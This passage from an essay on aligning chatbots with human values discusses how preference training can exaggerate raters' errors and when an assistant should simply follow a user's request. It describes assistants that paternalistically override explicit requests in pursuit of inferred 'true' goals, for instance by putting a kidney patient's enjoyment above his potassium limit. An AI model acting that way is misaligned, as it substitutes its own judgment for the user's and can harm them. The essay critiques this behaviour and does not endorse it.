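A better record of values also wouldn't change how training works. A person or another model would still have to score replies by how well they fit the values, and the chatbot would still learn to earn high scores. Training can therefore exaggerate an error made in an interview, just as it can exaggerate a slogan. For example, if the card about religious adherence slightly favored replies that mention scripture, the chatbot could learn to mention scripture nearly every time.

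These proposals suit different decisions. Comparisons are probably good enough for choosing between paragraphs and lists, and a standard for the role can keep slogans out of replies even when nobody knows why raters liked the slogans. A thick model would be most useful where a chatbot has to act for one person over a long time, because the chatbot would need to know what that person is trying to achieve. That raises the question of how far it should act on that knowledge.

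### When should an assistant just do what the user asks?

Much of the case for separating means from ends assumes that an AI system should serve the ends. But a person who asks for a means has usually already thought about the end, and she knows far more about her own life than the assistant does. An assistant that keeps looking for a deeper goal behind her requests treats her as someone who doesn't know what she wants, which is paternalism (interfering with a person's choices for her own good).

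Edelman and colleagues suggest that when a user expresses an interest in "healthy living", an assistant might ask what he cares about, which could be vitality and joy in physical activity instead of better test results. That question is sensible because the request is so vague. But if a man with kidney disease asks for a week of dinners that stay below the potassium limit his doctor set, he needs the assistant to keep to that limit, even though it is only a means and he may well care more about enjoying his food. If the assistant put his enjoyment first and suggested baked potatoes, which are high in potassium, he could end up in the hospital.

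In the father's case, the assistant shouldn't simply do as he asked. He has told it that he wants to be home before his children go to bed. Tired of dealing with invitations, he asks it to accept every meeting request automatically, and one arrives for half past five. Accepting would make him miss bedtime, so the assistant should hold the invitation and ask him. If he replies that the meeting is about his promotion and he wants to go, the assistant should accept it without reminding him about his children.

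The assistant has good reason to ask because he named the end himself and the meeting plainly conflicts with it. Answering takes him ten seconds, and he would lose an evening if the assistant chose wrongly. An assistant that had only guessed at his end would have much less reason to ask. It might notice that he often stays late and infer that he loves his work, or that he is avoiding his family, and his choices would fit either explanation. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system trying to infer people's "true" values can project arbitrary interpretations onto their behavior.

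People may also value the means for its own sake, as the engineer values automation. If an assistant assumed that she wanted free time and suggested hiring someone to answer her messages, it wouldn't be giving her what she wants. When an assistant can't tell whether the means itself matters to a user, it should do what the user asked and mention any obvious drawback. Refusing to help a user hurt someone is a different case, because the refusal protects a person other than the user.

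Comparison data may not teach an assistant when to ask a clarifying question. In Anthropic's dataset, Movva and colleagues found that direct advice was 7 percentage points more likely to win than a reply that asked one. If this means that direct advice wins 53.5% of comparisons between otherwise equal replies, a chatbot that originally asked a question half the time would ask one only 20% of the time after training with λ at 0.1.

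Some raters may dislike such questions because they find them patronizing, which is a good reason for a chatbot to ask fewer. But a rater who compares two replies to someone else's request isn't affected by the result. She sees that one assistant accepted the invitation and the other bothered the father with a question, but she never finds out whether he got home. A developer could learn more by asking him a week later whether the assistant helped him get home by bedtime and whether he wishes it hadn't asked.
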